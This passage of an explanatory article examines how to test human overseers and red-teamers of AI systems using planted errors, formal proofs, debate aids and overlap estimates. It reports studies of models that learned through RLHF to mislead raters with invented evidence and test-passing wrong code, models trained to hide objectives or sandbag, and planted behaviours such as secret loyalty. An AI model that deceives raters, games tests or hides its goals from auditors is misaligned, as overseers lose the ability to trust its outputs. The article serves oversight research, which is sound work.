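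4. They look for harm. This includes checking whether anybody acted on the planted mistake and whether staff have become anxious, too distrustful of the AI or inclined to use unmonitored chatbots instead.
5. They correct over-reliance, beginning with a simple warning and moving on to a course if it continues. If many people fail, the organisation may need to change its procedures or remove the AI.

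Hunter and colleagues illustrate this with doctors who use an AI system to draft emails to patients. In perhaps one email in a thousand, the system would insert a small but important medical mistake. If the doctor tried to send that email, the software would block it and flag her as possibly over-reliant on the AI. Doctors could suspend the drills when answering urgent messages.

The safeguards are sensible, but one planted error per thousand emails is far too few to measure any individual's performance. A doctor who sends 40 such emails a day would see about nine planted errors a year. If measuring her with a reliability of 0.8 took as many planted errors as it did for the airport screeners, it would take more than 20 years. At that rate, an organisation can only use a drill to measure how its staff perform as a group.

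A failed drill doesn't necessarily show over-reliance either. Under the definition, a doctor is over-reliant only if she would have done better by herself. If she doesn't know the correct dose, she will miss a wrong one whether or not she trusts the AI, and a warning to be more vigilant won't help her. Hunter and colleagues deal with this by assuming that doctors' own emails are generally accurate. It would be safer to test doctors without the AI too, as in the measurement of automation bias described earlier. If they reject only 60% of planted mistakes and answer only 60% of similar questions correctly by themselves, the hospital's problem isn't over-reliance.

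The drill also doesn't penalize false alarms, so a doctor who rewrote every draft from scratch would always pass. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that people can rely on AI too little as well as too much, but they leave a combined measure to future work. An examiner could create one with little extra work by also recording what each doctor does with drafts that experts have confirmed to be correct.

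Hunter and colleagues suggest that large organisations have the AI produce the mistakes. They told GPT-4o Mini, an OpenAI model, to mislead the user about which heart disorder causes a particular sound. It named the wrong disorder and gave a short, plausible reason. This takes much less work than writing planted errors by hand, but a model instructed to deceive may make different mistakes from one meant to answer correctly. The paper reports no trial of the drills but proposes one with at least 150 medical students, some working without AI, some with it, and some with it plus one or two drills and feedback.

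### Experts and an AI judge

An experiment in *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) gives an idea of how many planted errors experts catch. The researchers built an AI judge that rates teaching videos. They asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts then saw the AI's score and reasons for each quality, rated how far they agreed, and could change their own scores. The researchers had altered 34 of the AI's 120 scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention the planted errors.

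The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the AI's accurate scores. These rates give a d′ of 1.13, which is clearly better than guessing but only about half that of the overseer in the earlier examples. They also give a c of 0.72, which means the experts were reluctant to object. The experts caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors, which turn the best possible score on a five-point scale into the worst or the reverse.

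Dong and colleagues found that experts changed their own scores only 21% of the time when the AI's score was a planted error, and 17% of the time when it was accurate. They conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings. But an expert who gives a video a 4, then sees the AI give it a 1 and thinks the AI is wrong, is right to leave her score alone. Of the changes on planted items, only 17% moved towards the false score, or about 11 in 312 opportunities, so the planted errors did little damage even when the experts failed to object to them.

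The likely reason is that they scored the videos before they saw the AI's opinion. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment did not score first, and neither does a clinician who begins with an AI-written draft. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove this explanation, but an employer could test it by having half its overseers record a judgement before seeing the AI's. This would use up much of the time the AI is supposed to save, so it may only make sense for decisions where errors would do serious harm.

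Even the 44% may be too high for real mistakes. Errors were common in the test, because more than a quarter of the scores the experts saw had been altered. Dong and colleagues also discarded eight of the 34 planted errors, keeping only those that people could verify from the video alone and on which the experts' own opinions were clear. This made the answer key fairer but the test easier. One video contained a genuine mistake about when cells copy their DNA. All 12 experts accepted the explanation in their first round of scoring, though one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI detected the mistake. The researchers' rules would have excluded such an error from the planted ones, because recognising it takes knowledge from outside the video.

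### Whether drills improve anyone

Hunter and colleagues compare reliance drills to phishing simulations, in which a company sends its own staff fake scam emails. The comparison is useful because researchers have tested these simulations at scale. In a 2025 study, Grant Ho, Ariana Mirian and colleagues sent ten fake scam emails over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. They randomly assigned employees to a control group that got no lesson or to different kinds of lesson, which appeared when someone clicked a bad link.

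Employees who received the lessons fell for later emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. Most people spent a minute or less on the lesson, and many closed the page immediately. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fall for another email, but people who finish such lessons may be more careful to begin with. Staff who had recently taken the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

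This counts against the last step of a reliance drill, in which the organisation warns or retrains people who fail. The implications for the drills themselves are less clear. Everybody in the study, including the control group, received the fake emails, so the study can't show whether expecting a test keeps people alert. Ten emails in eight months is also far less practice than a screener gets from hundreds of planted weapons. Hit rates at the European airport did rise over four years, but that could be because screeners had become familiar with the images. For now, the case for using planted errors to measure performance is much stronger than the case for using them as training.

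In the same study, about 2% of recipients clicked on a link to update their email password, while about 31% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy. A company could therefore meet a pass mark by choosing an email that few people click on. Similarly, two hospitals that both claim their clinicians catch 90% of planted errors may have used errors of very different difficulty. To compare the hospitals, a regulator would need them to use the same planted errors, or would at least need data on how often other clinicians catch each one.

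### Planting errors in AI outputs safely

A missed TIP weapon can't hurt anyone because it exists only on the screen, but a planted overdose in a medical note could reach a patient. To test the clinicians who check AI-written notes, the hospital in the earlier example would need software that holds each planted note after the clinician approves it, restores the original draft and asks her to check that too, much as a screener looks at the bag again once the artificial weapon has gone. Otherwise the hospital would file a note that nobody had reviewed. The software must also hide the planted version from everyone else, which is hard to guarantee if notes pass automatically to the pharmacy or to colleagues. If the hospital can't guarantee this, it should test clinicians on old cases in a training system, even though they will then know that it is a test.

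The best source of realistic plants is probably a library of mistakes the AI has really made. But the library can contain only mistakes that somebody noticed, so the subtlest ones will be missing and clinicians will look better than they are. To find some of the missing mistakes, the hospital could have a second clinician compare a random sample of approved notes with recordings of the consultations. If 2% of drafts are wrong and the overseers catch 80% of the errors, as in the first example, 1,000 approved notes will contain four or five errors, which is too few to judge any individual. Over several years and many clinicians, these checks could show whether people who do well on the plants also let fewer real errors through, as the covert tests did for TIP.

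Planting errors also changes the work being measured. If 2% of notes contain real errors and the hospital plants errors in another 2%, clinicians will see errors twice as often and will probably become more willing to flag them. This is welcome, but the scores apply only while the planting continues. A hospital that plants errors for three months, issues certificates and stops can't assume that its clinicians' hit rates will stay as high.

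Finally, people may start to treat every error as a test. Buser and colleagues warn that when TIP reports that a suspicious bag contains no artificial weapon, a screener may wrongly assume the bag is safe. They recommend frequent covert tests with real objects, so that screeners expect to find more than planted images. A clinician who has caught 50 planted errors and never heard that one of her flags was genuine could make the same mistake. The hospital should tell her whenever a flag turns out to be a real error, and what would have happened to the patient if she had missed it.

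## Raters judging models trained to win their approval

A rater's mistakes can change the errors she sees later, because developers train models on her verdicts, whereas a screener who overlooks a gun doesn't change what is in the next bag. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on raters' verdicts, then adjust another model until the reward model scores its answers highly. Where raters can't tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct, the training rewards both.

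Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how training models to win raters' approval affects the raters' judgments, using two small models that are now long out of date. In the reading task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage of several thousand words and argued for it. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students from the freelancing site Upwork, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write their own tests and run it.

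Raters practised beforehand, and the researchers checked their error rates. The answer key for reading came from three to five people who had no time limit, and the key for programming was a set of about 34 tests per problem. Raters judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which:

| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF | Hit rate before and after |
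|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | People's verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 59% → 35% |
| Reading | General chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 53% → 30% |
| Programming | Two simple tests per problem | 29.6% | 47.9% | 70% → 52% |

The rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so harder questions can't explain the rise. RLHF barely made the models more accurate, yet raters approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row's setting, raters ended up misjudging 58.5% of all the answers they saw, which is worse than random guessing. They were still trying, since they used the full three minutes for both versions on the reading task, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

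RLHF changed the models' errors. Before it, the reading model sometimes began by defending answer A and ended by defending B, which raters easily noticed. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence, including made-up statistics, was more convincing. Because raters in a pilot wrote only two or three simple tests per program, Wen and colleagues rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests. After this training, its wrong programs often passed every test that raters wrote, whereas before, they had typically failed the first one. The new programs were also harder to read, which made raters depend even more on their tests.

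### A dispute over the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the original study's code and found that the reading model usually could not have worked out the right answer. During training, the software cut stories to about a tenth of their average length, and 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story. Training could therefore reward an argument for being persuasive but had almost no way to reward it for being correct.

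They repeated the training for the second row of the table, using the full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern didn't return, so it may also have depended on the older model or its instructions. They did not repeat the human part of the experiment. They accept that training on approval can teach models to mislead people, but dispute how much it does so in a normal setup.

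According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team answered that limited information was part of the design, since real raters can't check everything either. That is true of raters, but few developers would deliberately train a model on questions about stories it hadn't seen, so the 24-point rise probably overstates the effect of ordinary RLHF. The result is still relevant to questions too hard for a model to answer correctly, where it may have nothing better to offer than a persuasive wrong answer. The programming result seems somewhat more reliable, because the software cut off only about a third of the problem descriptions. However, it comes from ten students, and a limit on program length may have encouraged the dense code that confused them.

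*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found the same combination of approval and misleading language. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating, about 1.5 times the share before. On a shopping benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. These figures measure what evaluators liked and how the model wrote, but not how many errors a careful rater would have caught.

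### Why an old hit rate can be too high

Training on approval lowers a rater's hit rate even if her skill stays the same, because it removes the errors that raters notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which 70 are obvious and 30 subtle. Raters notice 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, and training removes whatever they notice. These invented numbers give the following results for a rater with the same abilities:

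| Model | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Caught | Missed | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 70 | 30 | 69 | 31 | 69% |
| New, with fewer errors | 7 | 24 | 11 | 20 | 36% |
| New, with as many errors as before | 23 | 77 | 36 | 64 | 36% |

In general, if h is the rater's hit rate on the old errors and v is the variance in how noticeable those errors are, then

new hit rate = h − v / (1 − h)

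Here v is 0.103, so the new hit rate is 0.69 − 0.103/0.31, or 0.36. If all errors were equally noticeable, v would be zero and the hit rate wouldn't change. The hit rate falls most when a model makes some errors that everyone sees and others that almost nobody sees.

The middle row describes successful training. The rater's hit rate has nearly halved, but fewer errors get past her than before because the model makes fewer. The bottom row is closer to what Wen and colleagues found, since their models hardly became more accurate. In both cases, a certificate based on the old model's errors would list a hit rate of 69% for a rater who now catches 36%. Exams for overseers go out of date whenever the model changes, but when the model has been trained to win raters' approval, the old score is likely to be too high.

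When examiners collect errors from the new model, they should therefore look especially for ones that earlier raters approved. It may also help to choose overseers who differ from the raters whose verdicts trained the model. A pharmacist might notice a wrong dose that general readers never questioned, but would probably miss the same errors as other pharmacists.

### When the output is research

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute apply this argument to AI-written research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Some developers hope that AI agents will do much of this research and help judge whether the next model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that these safety assessments could be badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage them.

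Some researchers argue that training an agent for human approval concentrates its mistakes among those that reviewers tend to miss. Some mistakes will also be unlike human ones. For example, an agent testing a model for scheming, the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model. Reviewers will have more papers to read, and eventually some arguments may be too difficult for any person to follow.

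An overseer could pass an exam on finding flaws in single papers and still overestimate how strongly several papers together support a claim. Suppose ten papers support the claim that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all rely on the same assumption, and it has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is about one in ten. Papers written by agents that share training data and weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are likely to share assumptions.

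Human scientists also write to please reviewers, and Bowkis and colleagues concede that scientists' work contains errors too. They expect the problem to be worse for AI because training optimises its output for approval more strongly. That seems likely, but they argue for it without measuring it, and they acknowledge that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. They also doubt that choosing and training better judges will be enough, because no selection procedure removes the limits of human judgement. An examiner needs outputs with known errors to find out how close a particular judge is to those limits.

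### Four sources of an answer key

The answer key can come from people who know more than the candidates. In sandwiching, non-experts judge a model whose ability lies between theirs and that of experts, and the experts supply the key. A hospital could have administrators judge a model's answers about surgery and score their judgments against surgeons' verdicts. Wen's reading task was a variant in which the people who set the key had more time instead of more expertise. Sandwiching can show whether people can judge work beyond their own knowledge, perhaps with some aid, as overseers of very capable models will need to do.

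It stops working when no expert is reliably better than the model. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected correct and flawed solutions in several fields, with experts' notes on what was wrong. On a set of difficult medical questions, the best model identified the recorded error in 80% of flawed solutions, while a single clinician identified it in 34%. Several clinicians had contributed to the answer key, so a panel might have done better than one person, though panel members also disagree with each other.

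Examiners can also plant the flaws themselves, as airports do with artificial weapons. Results from Recchia and colleagues suggest that candidates should have to explain each flaw as well as detect it. When experts assessed arguments about whether a program worked, they mostly recognised the bad arguments, but their explanations matched the recorded error only 60% of the time. For arguments that reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning, the figure was 26%, and the best model scored only 40%. Some of the mismatches may come from an ambiguous answer key, since two programmers can describe the same fault differently. Even so, if examiners counted only detections, they would miss how often candidates reject a bad answer for the wrong reason.

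Examiners can only plant flaws they understand, and success on planted flaws may not carry over to errors that arise from training. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that looks for signs of trouble in a model's internal activity. Such a detector had separated good programs from bad ones almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on the errors that RLHF had produced. People who have practised on planted errors could fail in the same way.

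Exams can also use later outcomes as an answer key, which doesn't depend on what the examiner knew when the candidate made her judgement. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research completed after a model's training data ends. Candidates could judge a model's predictions about a drug trial whose results came out last month, provided they hadn't read the news. Breast-screening exams already use later outcomes in this way. But outcomes involve luck, and a badly reasoned prediction can come true, so the exam would need many cases. In AI safety, waiting for the outcome may be harmful, because if reviewers wrongly approve a dangerous model, its behaviour after release would reveal the mistake too late.

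The strongest answer key is a formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines this as a proof checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer usually does the checking because there are so many steps. An examiner who has such a proof doesn't need to know more than the model, or even understand its argument.

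### From reading the proof to reading the statement

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely connected with the prime numbers. He had written the proof with the AI model Claude in Lean, a language for formal proofs. At 17 million lines, it was too long for anyone to referee by reading. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

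They had established that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiled, that it proved exactly that statement, and that several independent programs accepted the proof. Computers did most of this work. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Human judgement mattered most for the statement, because a computer can confirm that a proof establishes a statement without checking whether it is the one mathematicians had in mind.

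In this case the statement was easy to trust. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, identifies two files out of 175,187 that contain the whole claim. The hypothesis was already stated in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, where experts had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported on that formal statement more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

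Other statements are harder to check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but allows the numbers to be zero. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement, although nobody could prove it. A misstatement that is true and easy to prove would be more dangerous, because the proof would pass every automatic check.

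The post also examines 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily assume so. Sometimes even an expert can't quickly tell whether code states the intended theorem. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code, and a mistake in any definition could change what the statement means.

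An organisation could certify people for this job unusually well. The examiner would pair theorems in ordinary language with formal versions, some of them subtly altered, and ask candidates which pairs match. For many altered versions the correct answer would be indisputable, because the examiner could produce a case, like the zeros above, where one statement holds and the other fails. Candidates would still need enough time to read the definitions.

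Most AI outputs have no formal statement to check. A programmer can sometimes specify exactly what software must do, but nobody has formally defined a safe discharge letter or a fair hiring decision. Overseers have to judge these outputs directly, and increasingly they will have another AI system to help them.

### Certifying a person with an AI assistant

An examiner has to decide whether candidates may use help from an assistant. An unaided test shows what a candidate can do if the assistant fails, but it doesn't reflect her actual job if she'll always have one at work. Whether help improves her judgement depends on the kind of help.

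In debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested this on claims about COVID-19, with judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9% overall, while advice from a single AI lowered it slightly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is encouraging, though they were still wrong more than two times in five. The paper also reports a benefit on related topics, but its statistical test (p = 1.0) does not support this.

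Other forms of help have been less successful. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people judged answers from an AI they knew was usually right. In one, some participants had to consider the AI's arguments for both possible answers before they could question it freely. In the other, some received guidance from the AI on how to research its claims. The researchers concluded that meaningful help is hard to provide in this situation, which most overseers are also in.

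Help may also become less effective as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games in which debate worked best for a given gap in ability between overseer and system, but every method succeeded less often as the system grew stronger. An examiner therefore can't assume that a person and an assistant who pass together on this year's model will also pass on next year's.

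In critique, an assistant lists possible flaws for the person to consider. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested how many flaws such assistants find by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. For the seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted something a reader needed, such as one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures.

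Litvak ran the systems between March and June 2026, so newer ones may do better. He didn't give the papers to human reviewers, so nobody knows whether people would have caught the seven omissions. He also didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and some of those that didn't match a planted error may have identified real flaws in the original papers. A reviewer would have to work out which comments were right, and might start to skim them.

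### Shared blind spots

The case against certifying people together with their AI assistants is that an assistant may miss the same errors that the overseen model makes. Developers train many models on similar data and for similar kinds of approval, and a company may use one model for both jobs. A person with an assistant could then catch most planted errors, which the assistant can detect, but miss many of the model's own. She might do worse than she would alone if she has learned to relax when the assistant flags nothing.

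Some evidence suggests that AI systems tend to miss the same errors. If the 11 systems in Litvak's ranking had missed errors independently, their individual scores imply that about 0.015 errors out of 100 would have escaped all of them, but seven did. Models may also share weaknesses with people. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked frontier models to compare pairs of machine-learning research proposals that differed by one planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws and favoured proposals that were specific and followed conventional practice, even when those features contained the flaw. The same features could easily impress a busy human reviewer.

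The models' blind spots overlap only partly. Adding other systems to GPT-5.5 raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93, while running the same model again found nothing new. An employer can reduce the risk by choosing assistants from different developers and by not using the overseen model to check itself. Refusing all help can also lead to poor results, as the single clinician's score of 34% shows. These are good reasons to allow assistants, but they don't justify certifying a person and an assistant on their combined score alone.

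Suppose an assistant catches 71 of 100 errors, and two raters each accept all its correct warnings. A rater who also finds 60% of the 29 errors the assistant misses ends up with about 88, while one who finds only 10% ends up with about 74, nearly all of them caught by the assistant. Both raters would clear a pass mark of 70. The examiner should therefore report each rater's hit rate on the errors the assistant misses, along with how many of its false warnings the rater accepts.

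The certificate would also have to name the assistant and its version, and lapse when the assistant or the overseen model changes substantially. The examiner could check that candidates still read for themselves by including omissions like Litvak's seven in the part of the exam where the assistant is on but reports nothing.

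## Testing red-teamers with planted flaws

An overseer is given outputs and decides which ones are wrong, whereas a red-teamer has to decide what to type into a model that will respond to anything. He can count the flaws he finds, but nobody knows how many he missed, so his employer can't work out what share of the flaws he found.

Knowing how often a red-teamer finds serious flaws matters most when he reports none, because without that rate the developer can't tell how reassuring the report is. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model has a serious flaw. If the red-teamer finds such flaws 80% of the time, a clean report from him lowers the chance to 17%. If he finds them only 20% of the time, it lowers the chance only to 44%.

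The number of flaws a red-teamer finds is weak evidence of his skill, because a long list can come from a thorough search or from a model with many flaws. Automation has also made long lists easy to produce. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) used one model to attack another and found tens of thousands of failures, far more than people could write by hand. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores automated red-teaming on six measures, such as how many confirmed flaws it finds per unit of time and how much they differ from known ones. None of the six estimates how many flaws the search missed, which an examiner can measure only by planting flaws herself.

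### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams of researchers look for it, an exercise known as an auditing game. The objective was to exploit biases that Marks's team had invented and attributed to reward models. One was that reward models score recipes higher when they contain chocolate, so the model would add chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. Marks's team also trained the model not to reveal the objective when asked. The four teams did not know the objective or how the model had been trained.

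Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective within the three-day limit. Between them, they examined the model's internal activity, tried to provoke odd behaviour and searched the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

The fourth team had much worse access, so it would be unfair to call it less skilled. An examiner who wants to compare people has to give them all the same access. A certificate would also have to specify that access, because someone who can find a flaw when given the training data may fail without it, and outside red-teamers rarely get to see training data.

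The game is also weak evidence of how often such teams succeed. Three of the four teams succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%, and all four were looking for the same flaw. A red-teamer who finds only 10% of flaws would still pass an exam with one planted flaw 10% of the time.

### Adding models with nothing to find

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included sound models, which Marks's game lacked, so a team could raise a false alarm by flagging one. Sandbagging means performing worse on a test than one could, which might make a dangerous model look harmless. One group trained two models to sandbag and three harmless decoys, some with distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. Another group of three or four people then had to work out which models were sandbagging.

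After 160 person-hours, the searchers had identified one of the two sandbaggers, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three decoys. They then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, which helped them find the second sandbagger, but they classified only two of the five models correctly, the same score they would have got by calling every model a sandbagger.

Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate a detection rate from one team and ten models, five of which were for practice. The first phase took 32 person-hours per model, so testing one red-teamer on 20 flawed models would take 640 hours, or about four months. His hit rate would still be as uncertain as that of an overseer tested on 20 errors, and he wouldn't yet have looked at any sound models.

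AI red-teamers are much easier to test than human ones because they can start afresh each time, whereas a person who has learned the answer can't retake the same test. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and secret loyalty to a country, in 56 versions of a model, with one behaviour in each version. An AI investigator (Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that is now dated) searched each version 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool.

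Its success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, it succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned it from examples. The same red-teamer could therefore look excellent or mediocre depending on how the examiner planted the flaws.

The choice of flaw can even reverse a ranking. In one comparison, the investigator used either chat alone or chat plus the records of an automated auditing program called Petri:

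| Planted behaviour | Identified with chat alone | Identified with Petri's records |
|---|---|---|
| Concerning animal welfare | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
| Deferring to users | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| All 14 behaviours | 35.5% of runs | 30.9% of runs |

An examiner would have concluded that the records did harm after planting only the animal-welfare behaviour, but that they helped greatly after planting only deference. Two human red-teamers with different habits could easily rank in the opposite order if the planted flaw changed. An exam therefore needs many kinds of flaw, in proportions that its designers can justify, as in the blueprint for a medical exam.

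Two features of AuditBench would be unsuitable for certifying people. The investigator could make ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right, so it could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Sheshadri and colleagues also released the models and their training data, which is good for research but would let a human candidate look up the answers.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

Even a large, secret set of planted flaws might not resemble flaws that arise by accident. Taylor and colleagues think natural sandbagging could be easier to find than theirs, because a model might reveal its strategy in its written reasoning, or harder, if the model adapted to resist the search. Making more planted flaws can't settle this. The detector that Wen and colleagues tried failed on natural flaws, which is a reason for caution about relying on planted ones.

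As in other exams, failing is therefore stronger evidence than passing. A red-teamer who has plenty of time and good access but still can't find a flaw that an examiner planted probably shouldn't be the last person to check a model before release.

An examiner could also use natural flaws. She would give candidates an old version of a model and score them on whether they find the failures that users and researchers discovered after its release. These would at least be real flaws that the original red-teamers missed.

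### Estimating missed flaws from overlap

You can estimate how many flaws remain without planting any, using a method ecologists use to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) discusses the same method for two inspectors looking for defects, and it works for red-teamers too.

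Suppose one red-teamer finds 30 flaws in a model and another, working separately, finds 20. Ten flaws are on both lists. The second red-teamer found 10 of the first one's 30 flaws, or a third. If he finds a third of all flaws, then his 20 must be a third of the total, so there are 60. In general,

estimated total = first person's flaws × second person's flaws / flaws found by both

which here is 30 × 20 / 10 = 60. Together they have found 30 + 20 − 10 = 40 different flaws, so about 20 remain. The same numbers provide an estimate of each person's hit rate without an answer key. The second red-teamer's is 10/30, or 33%, and the first one's is 10/20, or 50%.

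With only ten shared flaws, luck can shift the estimate considerably. A standard margin-of-error formula gives a range of roughly 40 to 77 total flaws, so the pair may have found nearly all of them or only about half.

The calculation also assumes that the two people search independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. *Mark-Evaluate* (2020), which adapts the method to judge computer-written text, states the second assumption explicitly. That assumption is almost certainly false for red-teamers. People who took the same course tend to try the same tricks, find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones.

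For example, suppose the model really has 120 flaws and the two red-teamers' shared methods can reveal only half of them. Among those 60, they search independently, and their lists have 30, 20 and 10 flaws as before. Nothing in their results would reveal the other 60:

| | What the overlap suggests | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the model | 60 | 120 |
| Share found by the pair | 67% | 33% |
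| First red-teamer's hit rate | 50% | 25% |
| Second red-teamer's hit rate | 33% | 17% |

Red-teamers who swap tips during the search also make the estimate too low. If 15 flaws had been on both lists, the estimate would have fallen to 40. When a manager divides up the work, the estimate is too high. If one person tests medical questions and the other tests computer code, they may find only two of the same flaws, and the estimate rises to 300.

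With a larger group, an examiner can estimate how many flaws everyone missed by using a formula that the statistician Anne Chao published in 1984. It squares the number of flaws that exactly one person found and divides the result by twice the number that exactly two people found. If 24 flaws have one finder and 12 have two, at least 24² / (2 × 12) = 24 flaws were found by no one. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies Chao's approach to changes in a model's instructions, treats the estimate as a minimum because it errs low.

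The same calculation works with planted flaws if the examiner's list replaces the first red-teamer's. If she plants 20 flaws and a candidate finds 15, along with 30 natural ones, his hit rate is 75% and the model has an estimated 30 / 0.75 = 40 natural flaws. This estimate has the same weakness as other tests with planted flaws, since it assumes that the natural flaws are as easy to find as the planted ones.

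Before using any of these formulas, the examiner has to decide what counts as one flaw. If a red-teamer writes 50 messages that all extract the same customer's address, that could count as 50 flaws or one. If the examiner splits findings too finely, two people who found the same weakness will seem to have found different ones, and the estimate will be too high.

### Exams for penetration testers

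Penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission, have taken practical exams for years. OffSec, an American training company, awards the OSCP certificate to people who pass one. Candidates have just under 24 hours to break into six machines while a proctor watches remotely, then another 24 hours to write a report on how they did it. The passing score is 70 out of 100. Since 2024, OffSec has also issued a version of the certificate that expires after three years. CREST, a non-profit founded in Britain, offers exams at several levels that combine written questions with practical work, and its certificates also expire after three years.

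The examiners plant the weaknesses themselves, so they have a reliable answer key. In the exam for the Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP), a penetration-testing certification, candidates prove that they broke in by copying text from a file that only an intruder could read. This is far better evidence of skill than a multiple-choice quiz. Candidates also write a report, which tests whether they can explain the problem to the person who has to fix it.

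However, OSCP candidates know that every machine has a way in, so if they get stuck, they should keep looking. At work, a tester eventually has to decide that he has searched enough and tell the client that he found nothing serious, and an exam without secure machines can't test whether he does this well. Six machines are also a very small sample, like ten questions for a rater, so a candidate who happens to know the trick for one of them gets a big advantage.

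Leaks make this worse. In 2020, somebody posted folders of notes on CREST's exams online, and NCC Group, a large British security company, admitted they came from its training material. Practical tasks take much longer to write than multiple-choice questions, so examiners are tempted to keep using the same tasks.

The main argument for these exams is that the tasks resemble the job. Researchers could gather stronger evidence by comparing how many flaws certified and uncertified testers miss in the same systems, or by tracking how certificate holders perform at work, as researchers have done with doctors. Several companies now also sell certificates in AI red-teaming, but it isn't clear whether any has published evidence that its certificate holders find more flaws in real models. A buyer should ask for that evidence, how the issuer chose the pass mark, and whether the exam includes any models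 without planted flaws. Because AI models change quickly, these certificates should probably expire sooner than those for ordinary penetration testing.

### Certified people and accredited organisations

CREST also accredits companies by examining their procedures, such as how they protect clients' data, handle complaints and check their staff. A client then knows that the company is well run, but the company may still send a junior tester who misses the main weakness. An individual certificate shows that a tester passed an exam, but the tester's employer may allow only two days for a job that needs two weeks.

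AI developers have so far mostly relied on the reputation of outside testing organisations. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes the company's outside testers as organisations with "deep expertise" in evaluation, but doesn't mention testing that expertise. The same is true of the arrangements developers made in late 2026, when they began to let outside evaluators work inside their offices.

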